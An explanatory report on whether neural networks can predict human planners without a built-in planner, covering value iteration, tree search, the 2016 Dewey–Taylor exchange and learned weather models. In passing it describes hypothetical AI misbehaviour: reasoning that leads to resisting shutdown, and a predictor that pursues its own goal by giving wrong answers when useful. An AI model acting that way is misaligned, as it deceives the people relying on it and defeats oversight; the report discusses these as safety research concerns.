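# Can neural networks learn human planning from data, without a built-in planner?

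## What planning is and what a planning module does

Planning means choosing an action by working out the consequences of possible sequences of actions. A chess player who thinks two moves ahead is planning, and so is a navigation program that compares routes before it recommends a turn. Programmers have written planning procedures by hand since the 1950s. Neural networks instead acquire their behaviour by adjusting numerical weights to fit data, and researchers disagree about how much planning these networks can learn this way. In an online exchange usually dated to 2016, the AI safety researcher Daniel Dewey argued that a learned model could approximately predict people making plans without a hand-written planning procedure.

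A planner is any person or system that plans. A planning module is a part of a system, written by its designers, that carries out a planning procedure. A predictor is a model trained to output what some system, usually a planner in this report, will do next.

### A maze with four squares

Suppose a maze has two rows and two columns. Square A is at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. A wall stands between C and D, and the other borders between squares are open. A robot starts in A and has to reach D, so the shortest route is right, then down, and C is a dead end.

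The robot's position is the state, and its actions are up, down, left and right. The transition model describes which state follows when the robot takes a given action in a given state. For example, moving right from A leads to B, but moving right from C leaves the robot in C because a wall blocks it. The goal is represented by a reward of 1 for the move that enters D and 0 for every other move. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The best policy for this maze is to move right from A, down from B and up from C.

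Listing every sequence of actions and keeping the best is impractical for all but small problems, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With K options at each of N steps, there are K^N sequences, and *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) gives this count as the reason nobody can evaluate them all. In the maze, four moves over two steps make 16 sequences, and only one reaches D. A game with 30 options per turn has 30^4 = 810,000 sequences over four turns and about 590 trillion over ten. Workable procedures either reuse intermediate results or focus on a few promising sequences.

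### Value iteration

Value iteration reuses intermediate results. It computes a value for each state, meaning the total reward that the best behaviour would collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less; let it be 0.9. All values start at zero, and the procedure then repeats one update for every state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γV(s′) ]

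Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state according to the transition model. The values on the right-hand side come from the previous round. If an action can have several outcomes, the probability-weighted average of their values replaces V(s′).

In the first round, only B's value changes. Moving down from B earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, while no move from A or C earns anything. In the second round, A's value becomes 0.9, because moving right to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while moving down to C earns 0.9 × 0 = 0. The robot can now choose correctly in A. C's value changes in the third round, when moving up to A earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After that, no values change. D stays at 0 because the run ends there.

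| Square | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Value spreads outwards from the goal by one square per round, so it takes ten rounds to reach a square ten moves away, and each round can start only after the previous one has finished. In the small maze, a round takes only twelve sums, three squares times four moves. But the work per round grows with the number of states. Backgammon has more than 10^20 positions, so a computer that updated a million of them per second would need over three million years for a single round.

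### Monte Carlo tree search

Search means examining possible sequences of future actions one after another to find a good one. Value iteration plans without search in this sense, since it never follows an individual sequence. Monte Carlo tree search does follow individual sequences, growing a tree of possible futures from the present state and adding more branches where earlier trials went well. The computer scientist Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined this method with neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

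Each trial has four steps. In selection, the program starts at the root of the tree and, at each node, follows the action with the highest score among those it has already tried. In expansion, it tries a new action and adds the resulting state to the tree. In evaluation, it estimates how good the new state is. The classic method is to play random moves to the end of the game, but AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, uses a neural network's estimate instead. In backing up, the program adds the result to the record of every action on the path back to the root. When time runs out, it plays the action with the most trials.

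Suppose a trial in the maze lasts three moves and succeeds if the robot reaches D. If the robot first moves right, it reaches B with two random moves left, and its chance of success is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 37.5%. If it first bumps into the outer wall, its chance is 1/16. If it first moves down, it reaches C, which is three moves from D, so it can't succeed with the two moves it has left. Even random play therefore gives information about which first move is better.

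Selection has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. A common score for a move is w/n + c√(ln T / n), where w is the number of times it has succeeded, n is the number of times it has been tried, T is the total number of trials through the node, and c is a constant, often √2. Suppose right has succeeded in two of four trials, and down, up and left have each failed twice. Right then scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57 and the others score 1.52, so the program tries right again. If that trial fails, right falls to 1.38 and the others rise to 1.55, so the program tries one of them next.

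The method is also used outside board games. *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes using the same four-step cycle and a language model to test database software.

Either procedure becomes a planning module when designers build it into a larger system. Both need a transition model, although tree search can use a simulator that returns one outcome at a time. The model lets them adapt immediately. If somebody moves the wall and corrects the model, the same code finds the new route.

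### Policies learned from data

A neural network can represent a policy directly, taking a picture of the maze as input and giving a probability for each of the four moves. Nobody has to write a procedure that compares possible futures. There are two main ways to train such a network.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of a person or system. The data are M pairs, each made up of a state sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took there. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the log-loss:

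L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

The term π(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability that the network gives to the recorded action. If the demonstrator went right in A and the network gave that move a probability of 0.25, the pair adds 1.39 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. The formula contains no goal, reward or next state, so the consequences of actions influence the trained policy only through their effect on the demonstrator's choices.

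Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, without giving it a transition model or a search procedure. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard version of this method. After the network acts, training shifts its weights in the direction (g − v) ∇ log π(a | h), where g is the reward collected from that point on, v is the network's estimate of that reward and h is the history of observations. Actions become more probable when they turn out better than the estimate and less probable when they turn out worse. A network that moved from A through B into D would go right somewhat more often the next time, without ever being given a description of where "right" leads.

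### Value iteration networks

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built a system that falls between the hand-written planner and the learned policy. It uses the fact that a round of value iteration on a grid has the same form as two standard layers of an image-recognition network. The first, a convolutional layer, applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it can compute r(s,a) + γV(s′) for all squares at once, with a separate output channel for each action. The second, a pooling layer, keeps the largest number across the channels, which is the "max" in the update. Repeating the two layers performs more rounds of value iteration, and ordinary training methods can adjust all the weights.

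The network learned from training which parts of the picture count as goal or obstacle, where each action leads, and how to turn values into a move. The designers chose the grid of states, the set of actions, the alternation of sums and maxima, a number of rounds proportional to the size of the maze, and a rule that passes only the values for the robot's present square to the final layer. So when Tamar and colleagues write that the network can "learn to plan", the phrase refers to learning the numbers inside a planning procedure that the designers had already built in.

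The built-in structure helped on large, unfamiliar mazes. Tamar and colleagues trained their value iteration network and two conventional networks on optimal routes, then tested all three on new random mazes. On 8 × 8 grids, all three reached the goal in more than 97% of cases. On 28 × 28 grids, the value iteration network reached it in 97% of cases, against 76.6% for the better conventional network. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional network could in principle learn the best policy for every maze, given examples that cover every configuration, and they present the built-in structure as a way to reduce the data needed. Consistent with this, performance dropped when they gave each round its own weights instead of sharing one set, and it dropped more when training data were scarce.

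A fixed structure also builds in some mistakes. The original grid design uses the same transition weights at every square, so it treats every action as available everywhere. In the four-square maze, moving right works in A but fails in C. The shared weights cannot represent this difference, so the network has to learn a penalty that makes the impossible move unattractive. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis on robot navigation, identifies this assumption as a problem. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports an experiment in which a trained value iteration network never fully learned to rule out forbidden moves and often stopped at a square with a higher value than its neighbours.

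Guez and colleagues compared the value iteration network with a general-purpose recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activity back in and has no planning structure. After a million steps of training on 32 × 32 mazes, the value iteration network solved 80% and the recurrent network 30%. After ten million steps, they solved 97% and 99%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can make the level unsolvable, the value iteration network ended at 56% and the recurrent network at 99%. Value iteration over a map of squares suits a maze, but it was a handicap in Sokoban, where the map doesn't match the problem because the state includes the position of every box.

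### Predicting, planning well and containing a planner

Three questions about a network are easy to confuse. The first is whether it can predict a planner, measured by how well its outputs match the planner's recorded choices. The second is whether it can plan well itself, measured by whether it reaches the goal, including in mazes that were not in its training data. The third is whether it contains a planning computation, meaning that something inside it works out the consequences of actions and uses them to choose.

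The 2016 maze experiment shows that a network can be better at predicting a planner's moves and still be worse at planning. On the 28 × 28 grids, the better conventional network predicted the optimal planner's individual moves slightly more accurately than the value iteration network did, with 9% wrong against 11%, but it completed a fifth fewer routes. Tamar and colleagues explain that the conventional networks learned the easily predictable stretches and failed on the complete task, whereas the value iteration network made its errors on less important parts of the route. An average over single moves gives a mistake that ruins the route the same weight as a harmless one. Good planning doesn't guarantee accurate prediction either, since a flawless maze solver will mispredict a person who always looks into the dead end first.

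A system can predict a planner's moves without containing a planning computation. For example, a lookup table with the entries "A: right, B: down, C: up" predicts every move of a robot that runs value iteration in the maze, and a robot that followed the table would reach D just as quickly. But the table has no transition model or values and makes no comparisons. It only stores the results of planning done elsewhere.

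The difference shows once the wall moves from between C and D to between B and D. A robot that reruns value iteration with the corrected transition model now goes down and then right. A robot that follows the table still goes to B and pushes against the wall forever. Value iteration with the *old* transition model fails in the same way, so a system that contains a planner can still plan badly.

A larger table could cover the moved wall too. For a 2 × 2 grid, a table with 192 rows covers every arrangement of walls, goal and starting square. For a 28 × 28 grid in which any square may be an obstacle, there are 2^784 arrangements, roughly 10^236, and no computer could store them. The lookup table therefore shows that predicting a planner without planning is logically possible, but not whether a network would do so in practice. A network that predicted a planner accurately across such large mazes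 could not have memorised them. It would have to compute its answers, perhaps by planning or perhaps by shortcuts that give the same answers as planning on most of the mazes anyone has tried.

Researchers differ on how much the distinction matters. Guez and colleagues note that many definitions of planning emphasise its mechanism (explicit look-ahead) over its effect (foresight). They measured the effect, by testing whether a network generalises to new puzzles, learns from little data and improves with extra thinking time. They also ask whether a definition should exclude a network trained to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. Under the definition at the start of this section, the answer depends on how the network does it. The same difficulty arises with people, whose planning Kuperwajs and colleagues call "an internal and inherently unobservable process". Psychologists mostly infer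 it by fitting models to people's choices, such as models in which a person searches a tree of possible moves. A good fit is primarily evidence that the model predicts those choices, and only indirect evidence about the mechanism behind them.

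## The argument that planners can be predicted without built-in planning

A model can fit a person's choices without sharing the mechanism behind them, at least when the choices are easy. Dewey and Jessica Taylor discussed whether this also holds for hard choices, in the comments under Taylor's notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems. Taylor was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, appears only in Taylor's paraphrases. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose proposals had prompted the conversation, also wrote a long comment.

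A goal-directed system chooses actions by how well their consequences serve its goal. An act-based system chooses each action by what its user wants from it in the short term. Christiano lists three kinds of act-based system on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer. All three depend on predicting something about a person. If nobody can build a good predictor of people without first working out a theory of planning, act-based systems still require solving that hard problem, which they seemed to avoid.

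### The claim that Dewey disputed

Taylor's notes used "consequentialist" for anything that chooses actions by their consequences. In this debate the word means roughly the same as "planner" and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* explains that safety researchers care about such reasoning because actions like resisting shutdown help with many different goals, so a system that reasons from goals to actions may arrive at them without anyone intending it.

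The notes made two claims about predicting planners. The first, which Rice quotes in *Possibility of act-based agents*, was that a predictor that can predict a system containing a consequentialist, such as a person in a room, must use some consequentialist machinery internally. The second was that the predictor's designers therefore probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning before they can build it.

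Dewey objected to the second claim. He expected that people would eventually build predictors for a wide variety of systems without first understanding every interesting subset of them, and he asked why planners should be an exception. He had already discussed the claim with Soares and still did not see why it should be true.

The second claim follows from the first only if we also assume that designers must understand whatever their system does internally. That is true of value iteration, which somebody has to write down, but much less obvious for a network whose weights come from training. A predictor might therefore contain a planning computation, as the first claim requires, even if its designers could not explain how it works.

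### Soares's argument

In Taylor's paraphrase, Soares began by saying that if a system predicts a person making plans, there must be some reason it succeeds. He considered two possible reasons.

The system might simulate the person physically. Taylor compared this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program of n bits gets a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count more. Given enough observations, the method would find a program that describes the physical processes in the person's body and run it forward. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and even a single physical simulation of a person would take far too much computation. Soares concluded that a practical predictor is unlikely to work this way.

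The alternative was that the system works out what the person is trying to achieve, plans toward the same goal with its own planning abilities, and outputs the resulting plan as its prediction. This is much cheaper because the system can ignore the person's neurons. A chess player uses the same shortcut when she looks for her opponent's best move and expects him to play it. (Inferring goals from behaviour is a research field of its own.)

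If the predictor works like this, its accuracy depends on how well it plans. Soares argued that nobody could be confident in its predictions without some understanding of how it plans. He added that people who study correct planning run into unsolved theoretical problems, including some in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A system that predicts people well would seemingly have to solve some of the same problems.

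Taylor wrote that she was unsure what to think of the argument, and later that she was trying to state it in its strongest form but was not completely convinced by it.

The argument depends on the list of explanations being complete. A predictor could also learn regularities in how people behave that are much simpler than a physical simulation and involve no planning toward the person's goal. For example, a colleague who knows that someone always takes the stairs can predict that they will do so again without considering what they want or comparing routes.

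### Dewey's reply

Dewey's reply started from this third possibility. He had in mind something like an approximate model of a person at the level of thoughts and habits, or the kinds of model that machine learning was already producing. His reasoning can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. Approximate, learnable models suffice to predict most systems of interest.
2. People who make plans are such systems. Dewey thought that a model far simpler than his full brain could approximately predict most of his behaviour.
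3. A system does not need hand-made "weather faculties" to predict weather, or physics faculties to predict physical systems.
4. Computer vision is a skill that networks have learned from data, and the analogy suggests that they can learn planning too.
5. Humans already plan with neural networks, namely their brains.

Conclusion: an AI system does not need hand-made planning faculties to learn to predict planners approximately.

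The premises make the conclusion more plausible without proving it. The first two concern prediction directly, and their weak point is the word "most". Much of what people do is routine, so a model could predict their commute and their usual email replies but fail on a decision that took hours of thought. An average over all choices can hide such failures, as it did in the maze experiment by Tamar and colleagues. A fair test of Dewey's conclusion must measure predictions separately for the choices that required planning.

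The weather premise is an argument from precedent, and learned weather models have strengthened it since he wrote. Its relevance depends on whether people resemble the atmosphere in the ways that matter for prediction. Soares's argument gives a reason to doubt that they do: a person's next action, unlike a storm's next movement, can depend on a long calculation about the future.

Dewey's premises about vision and the brain, which he added in a parenthesis, suggest that a network can learn to plan, whereas his conclusion is about predicting planners. The premises still help him answer Soares, who holds that a good predictor infers a person's goal and plans toward it. Even if Soares is right, if networks can learn to plan, then a network can predict people this way without a hand-written planner.

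Dewey's conclusion also doesn't depend on what the trained predictor contains. It would still be true if training produced a network with a tree search in its weights, because no designer would have put the search there. It would be false if predictors without a built-in planning module kept failing on choices that predictors with one got right.

Dewey limited the claim in other ways. Taylor had contrasted ordinary neural networks with neural Turing machines, which are networks that learn to read and write an attached memory over many steps. Dewey replied that he was not claiming that either would suffice. They were examples of efficiently learnable models without built-in planning faculties, which he expected to become increasingly successful at predicting human decisions. He also claimed only that such models could predict decisions "approximately", and never said how accurate the predictions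 had to be.

### Serial thought

Taylor had asked Soares about the analogy with computer vision, and she reported three reasons why vision seemed easier. The first was that vision does not require serial thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it. Planning often does require it, as the successive rounds of value iteration show. A network that runs its input through a fixed stack of layers has only a fixed number of steps available, however long the route. (Computer scientists have since worked out formal limits of this kind.)

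This is a serious objection to one kind of network, but it doesn't apply to learned models in general. A system that reuses its layers, or that writes to a memory and reads from it again, can take more steps on a harder problem. Dewey's examples included such a system, and his argument didn't require the whole computation to fit into a single pass.

Soares's second reason was that humans solve vision with something similar to neural networks. This distinguishes vision from planning only if humans plan in some other way. Dewey's remark about the brain was evidently a response to this reason.

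### Choosing which thoughts to think

Taylor's own main objection was about how people decide what to think about. In her simplified picture, a person facing a hard question uses quick pattern recognition to pick a strategy, follows it for a while, then uses pattern recognition again to pick the next thought, and continues until an answer appears. She expected the brain's actual algorithm to be much more complicated but to share some of these features.

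A system that predicts a human planner also has to choose which lines of thought to pursue. Suppose a mathematician answers a question by breaking it into parts and solving each one. To predict the answer, which is presumably correct, the system might have to break the question up too, though not necessarily into the same parts. If it chooses unhelpful parts, its work contributes little to the prediction, and it needs an enormous amount of hardware to compensate. For example, a problem with six steps and ten possible next thoughts at each step has a million lines of thought. A system that can narrow the options to the two most promising at each step has only 64 to examine.

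Taylor concluded that a system that can select its computations well enough to predict a person plans what to compute at least as competently as the person plans how to answer. She thought this was clear when the person thinks for two weeks but less clear for one minute, because shallow pattern recognition might sometimes predict the result of a minute's thought.

How much planning such a prediction takes also depends on what the system has to predict. A model of a mathematician's habits can easily predict that she will spend the next two weeks at her desk, but predicting the proof she will have at the end is nearly as hard as finding it. Dewey's claim is most convincing for predictions of the first sort, and Taylor's objection is strongest for the second.

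Taylor thought that very good weather prediction would also need some selection, such as deciding to simulate the clouds over an important region in detail. She thought a simple form would be enough, in which a designer trains a network to choose which simulations to run and rewards it according to how much each one improves the forecast. She did not expect such primitive planning to be enough to predict a person who does novel research for more than an hour.

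Dewey answered that the argument had changed. The original claim was that predicting planners requires planning faculties because the predictor has to emulate the planner, but Taylor was now arguing that predicting *anything* well requires decisions about what to compute. Dewey was more sceptical that these decisions require a deep theoretical understanding of decision-making. He suggested that a very ordinary understanding might be enough, such as knowing that running a computation gives its result and that running it again gives the same result.

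### Planning toward the wrong goal

Soares's third reason for setting planning apart from vision was that planning toward the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object. Taylor described how a system trained only to predict could end up planning toward the wrong goal. The system might be very good at planning toward goals but only mediocre at identifying which goal a person has. It would then predict well during training but occasionally, in later use, output a plan optimised for something the person did not want.

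For example, suppose that in the four-square maze, 95 of every 100 people who start in A are heading for D, and the other five want to stop in B. All of them first move right, so that move does not reveal their goal. A predictor that always plans toward D will predict "down" from B and be correct 95% of the time. For the other five people, its plan is flawless but leads to the wrong square, so better planning would not remove the error.

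Whether such an error is dangerous depends on how people use the output. A wrong forecast of somebody's route does little harm if it only goes into a psychologist's results. But an imitation learner carries out the action it predicts, so it may act on a competent plan for the wrong goal. This is why the issue mattered for act-based systems in particular. Dewey pointed out that this issue is separate from whether anyone can build the predictor without understanding planning.

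### Christiano's position

Christiano partly agreed with the argument for planning machinery, despite his interest in learned systems. He wrote that people use something vaguely consequentialist on hard cognitive problems of all kinds, when they decide which strategy to try, what to focus on and what to ignore. He was not sure which prediction problems require the predictor to do the same and which ones a brute-force search for predictors (in effect, ordinary training) can solve directly. He mentioned a rule of thumb for telling them apart, which he attributed to "Ilya" (probably Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI), that developers can directly train a network to do anything a human can do in 100 milliseconds.

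The reasoning behind such a cutoff is presumably about serial steps. A neuron fires perhaps ten times in 100 milliseconds, so the brain cannot perform a long chain of operations in that time, and a network with a moderate number of layers can match the chain's length. Recognising a face takes not much longer than this. One minute contains 600 such intervals and two weeks contain about 12 million, so the exchange covered a very wide range of tasks:

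| How long the person thinks | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | Developers can train a network on the task directly | Christiano, attributing it to "Ilya" |
| One minute | Shallow pattern recognition may predict the answer in some cases | Taylor |
| More than an hour, on novel research | Primitive planning will not give decent predictions | Taylor |
| Two weeks | The predictor clearly has to choose well which thoughts to think | Taylor |

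None of these figures came from an experiment, and Christiano himself offered the cutoff only as "something like" the right boundary.

He did think that an intelligent agent's behaviour was a kind of universal example of something hard to predict without consequentialist computation. Aiming to build only a predictor of people therefore does not necessarily make the problem easier. Leaving planning machinery out of the design might even make things worse, because training would probably produce some anyway and nobody would know how it worked. Christiano called this argument mostly right.

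But he expected that training could produce the necessary computation. He doubted that anyone could directly train a simple model to solve every cognitive problem that a human can solve. He thought it more promising to train a simple model to control other computational machinery, so that the combined system could solve hard problems, and he expected at least part of that system to need reinforcement learning. This design closely resembles Taylor's picture of human thought, in which quick judgements direct a longer process. It also shows how learned systems could handle much longer tasks even with a 100-millisecond limit on direct training.

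Christiano disagreed with MIRI about what researchers should do next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wanted to settle foundational questions such as the right decision theory in advance, partly because an agent that starts with the wrong one may see no reason to change it. Christiano replied that an agent that defers to humans could use a wrong theory and let people correct it later. In a related discussion on Arbital, he proposed first making sure that every problem can be attacked as a learning problem. He also complained that Yudkowsky tended to grant that something was "just" a prediction problem and then add that solving it would require understanding something else.

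Other writers have debated why training would produce a planner at all. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one commenter objects that developers simply fit a model to past observations and extrapolate it, so a predictor is not like an agent trapped in a box. The reply is that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. The objection describes the training method correctly, but the method does not determine what kind of computation the trained model will use. The reply is also inconclusive, since heuristics may be easier to find and good enough for the data.

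### What they agreed on and what they did not

By the end of their exchange, Taylor agreed with Dewey's original point. She wrote that a neural Turing machine has no built-in planning, and that if it plans well, it does so because it learned internal rules that make its plans useful for prediction. She thought people could probably produce planning abilities this way without understanding how the planning worked inside. She apologised for misreading his question and said they did not seem to disagree about it.

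Taylor thought the controversial claim was that people need to understand planning to train *safe* predictors of humans who make plans. Dewey asked whether "safe" meant anything beyond "accurate". Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a somewhat accurate one might not be, and that with realistic computing resources people would get the somewhat accurate kind. As an extreme example, she described a predictor that pursues its own goal, giving correct answers some of the time and wrong ones whenever that serves the goal. Her first point needs a qualification, because a system that acts on perfect predictions of a person is only as safe as that person would be in the same position.

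Taylor's case for studying theory relied on unusual situations. If a predictor plans toward a person's goal, it uses some decision theory, and the right one has to be among the hypotheses that training can reach. This could matter if, for example, the person is writing a paper on decision theory. One reply in the thread was that a model with a bad decision theory probably has a similar model with a better one, and that training will switch to the better model once some examples distinguish the two. Small corrections are also much easier to cover than complete models. If predictors can vary in 20 independent yes-or-no respects, there are 2^20 (about a million) different predictors but only 20 single changes to consider. Another reply was that a wrong decision theory is a mild failure, and that a method that cannot handle it has no hope against a predictor that deliberately misleads people.

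The correction argument works only if the training data contain examples on which the better and worse models differ. In Taylor's scenario, the data may not contain such examples, since the dangerous errors appear after training. Dewey, too, wanted to know how developers could make such predictors accurate and keep them from working against people, and he suspected that this question contained many interesting problems.

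### Four claims that evidence can test

Yudkowsky told Christiano on Arbital that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their differences before the mission-critical stage. The exchange between Dewey and Taylor does contain claims that researchers can test on existing systems:

1. *A network without a planning module can predict people's choices about as well as a model with a built-in planner.* This is the closest measurable version of Dewey's conclusion. It would fail if the model with the planner kept a clear lead even when the network had plenty of data, particularly on choices that took a person long thought.
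2. *Training can produce a planning computation in a network that nobody gave a planner.* Christiano expected this and Taylor thought it likely. Good performance alone cannot establish it. Researchers have to find information about future actions or states inside the network and show that changing this information changes what the network does.
3. *The number of serial steps available to a network limits how well it can plan, or predict planning.* If Soares was right about this, accuracy should fall as problems require longer chains of steps. It should recover at least partly when the same kind of network can run for longer or write down intermediate results.
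4. *A partly accurate predictor of planners can produce competent plans for the wrong goal.* Taylor's worry implies that some errors will be of this kind, where a more reassuring view would expect mostly clumsy or random mistakes. Researchers can test it by training a system where two goals call for the same actions and then changing the circumstances so that the goals call for different ones.

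## Weather and physics as precedents

In 2016, when Dewey used weather as a precedent, the major forecasting centres relied on hand-written physics. Leading centres now run learned models as well, so researchers can compare the two approaches on the same storms and heatwaves. They can test whether a network can predict a complicated system without hand-written rules, and whether a network that predicts well has learned how the system works.

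### A forecast from equations

A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A computer then calculates how that state will change by solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a three-dimensional grid, one short time step at a time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this with its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The high-resolution version, HRES, has grid points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026).

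Here is a much simplified time step. Suppose a steady west wind blows at 10 metres per second and the grid points are 100 km apart. The temperature is 15°C here and 10°C at the next point to the west. In one hour the air moves 36 km, or 0.36 of the distance between points, so the new temperature here is

T_new = T_here − 0.36 × (T_here − T_west) = 15 − 0.36 × 5 = 13.2°C

A real model also calculates wind, pressure and humidity, each of which affects the others. Clouds and other processes smaller than the grid spacing need separate approximations, which meteorologists also write by hand.

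Nobody knows the starting state exactly, so forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 forecasts have rain in London on Friday, the chance of rain is about 30%.

### A forecast from a network

A learned model replaces the equations with a network trained on past weather. In the simplified example, a programmer could write T_new = a × T_here + b × T_west and fit the numbers a and b to old records. If the wind had always blown at 10 metres per second, training would find values near 0.64 and 0.36 without anyone describing the wind. If the wind then doubled, the fitted rule would still give 13.2°C, but the correct answer would be 11.4°C. A larger model can take the wind as an input and learn its effect if the records cover a wide enough range of winds.

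ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), predicts the weather six hours ahead. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, describe its design, and Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe the version that ECMWF released in August 2025, six months after AIFS entered regular service. One step works as follows:

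1. The network receives two states of the atmosphere, the present one and the one from six hours earlier. Each state gives temperature, humidity, horizontal wind and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 pressure levels above 542,080 points. That makes at least 65 numbers per point, or about 35 million per state. The network also receives surface conditions and fixed facts such as the height of the ground.
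2. An encoder condenses this information onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points.
3. Sixteen layers pass information between neighbouring points on the coarse grid.
4. A decoder converts the result back to the original grid, which gives the state six hours from now.

The program then uses the predicted state as its next input and repeats the step. Forty repeats give a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

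Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual state. The network learns at first only from single six-hour steps, then from chains of up to twelve steps, in which it continues from its own imperfect predictions.

The repetition matters for Soares's point about serial thought because a ten-day forecast runs the network's 16 middle layers 40 times, which makes 640 layers of calculation in sequence. Learned weather models therefore don't show that a single pass through a network is enough for a long calculation.

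### How the two compare

Google DeepMind's GraphCast was among the first learned models to beat HRES weather forecasts on most standard measures. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model classified extreme heat better than HRES five and ten days ahead, but worse 12 hours ahead.

The advantage has since held up in daily use. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) puts the errors of AIFS 5 to 15% below those of the IFS for most surface and upper-air variables in the medium range. Lang and colleagues had earlier estimated that, for longer forecasts, a learned forecast was as good as a conventional one made more than 12 hours later. For ocean waves, *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports errors about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, equivalent to gaining roughly a day of forecast time.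 AIFS does worse than the IFS in some places, including parts of the upper atmosphere, where its designers gave errors less weight in training.

Ensembles need a different measure, because their output is a range of possibilities. A common one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most x, y is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives equal chances to 20°C and 22°C and the actual temperature is 22°C, the score is 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. A forecast that gave 20°C a probability of 1 would score 2.

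*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used this score to compare ensemble forecasts of 2022 land temperatures. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherGen, the operational version of DeepMind's earlier GenCast model, scored 17% better. A simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years, improved the IFS ensemble's score by 14%. So a fair part of the learned models' lead probably comes from removing systematic errors, which forecasters can also do without replacing the physics-based model.

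### The physics in the training data

These results support Dewey's premise that a predictor doesn't need hand-made weather faculties, but the learned models depend on hand-written physics in other ways. Most of them learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF simulated past decades with a physics-based model, repeatedly adjusting it towards the available observations. Balloons, satellites and weather stations observe only part of the atmosphere, so the model supplied the missing values. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the output of a conventional weather model.

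AIFS then trains further on the states that ECMWF prepares with the IFS for its daily forecasts, and it starts each new forecast from such a state. This dependence on the IFS caused trouble in 2025, when the first operational version of AIFS began to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) lists among the causes a new version of the IFS, which had changed the soil moisture values that AIFS received even though the atmosphere had not changed. ECMWF released a corrected version of AIFS that August.

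The designers also built a few physical rules into the network. An earlier version of AIFS often predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes predicted more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that sets negative rainfall to zero and calculates convective rain as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of total rain, which substantially improved rainfall forecasts. These rules are tiny compared with the IFS, but they are still knowledge about weather that people built in by hand.

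Wessel and colleagues mention some newer models that forecast directly from observations. If these become as accurate as the others, the precedent will no longer depend on physics in the inputs. In its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), ECMWF says it aims to combine learned and physics-based models.

Training data for predicting people have one advantage over weather data and one disadvantage. A record of someone's choices comes from a real human planner, so nobody needs a theory of planning to produce it. But the record leaves out nearly everything that went on in the person's head, whereas the ERA5 weather reconstruction gives a value for every variable at every grid point. Nobody has a comparable reconstruction of human thought for a network to learn from.

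### Storms missing from the training data

A network may predict familiar weather well but fail on weather unlike any in its training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing strong tropical cyclones from the data and retraining the network from scratch.

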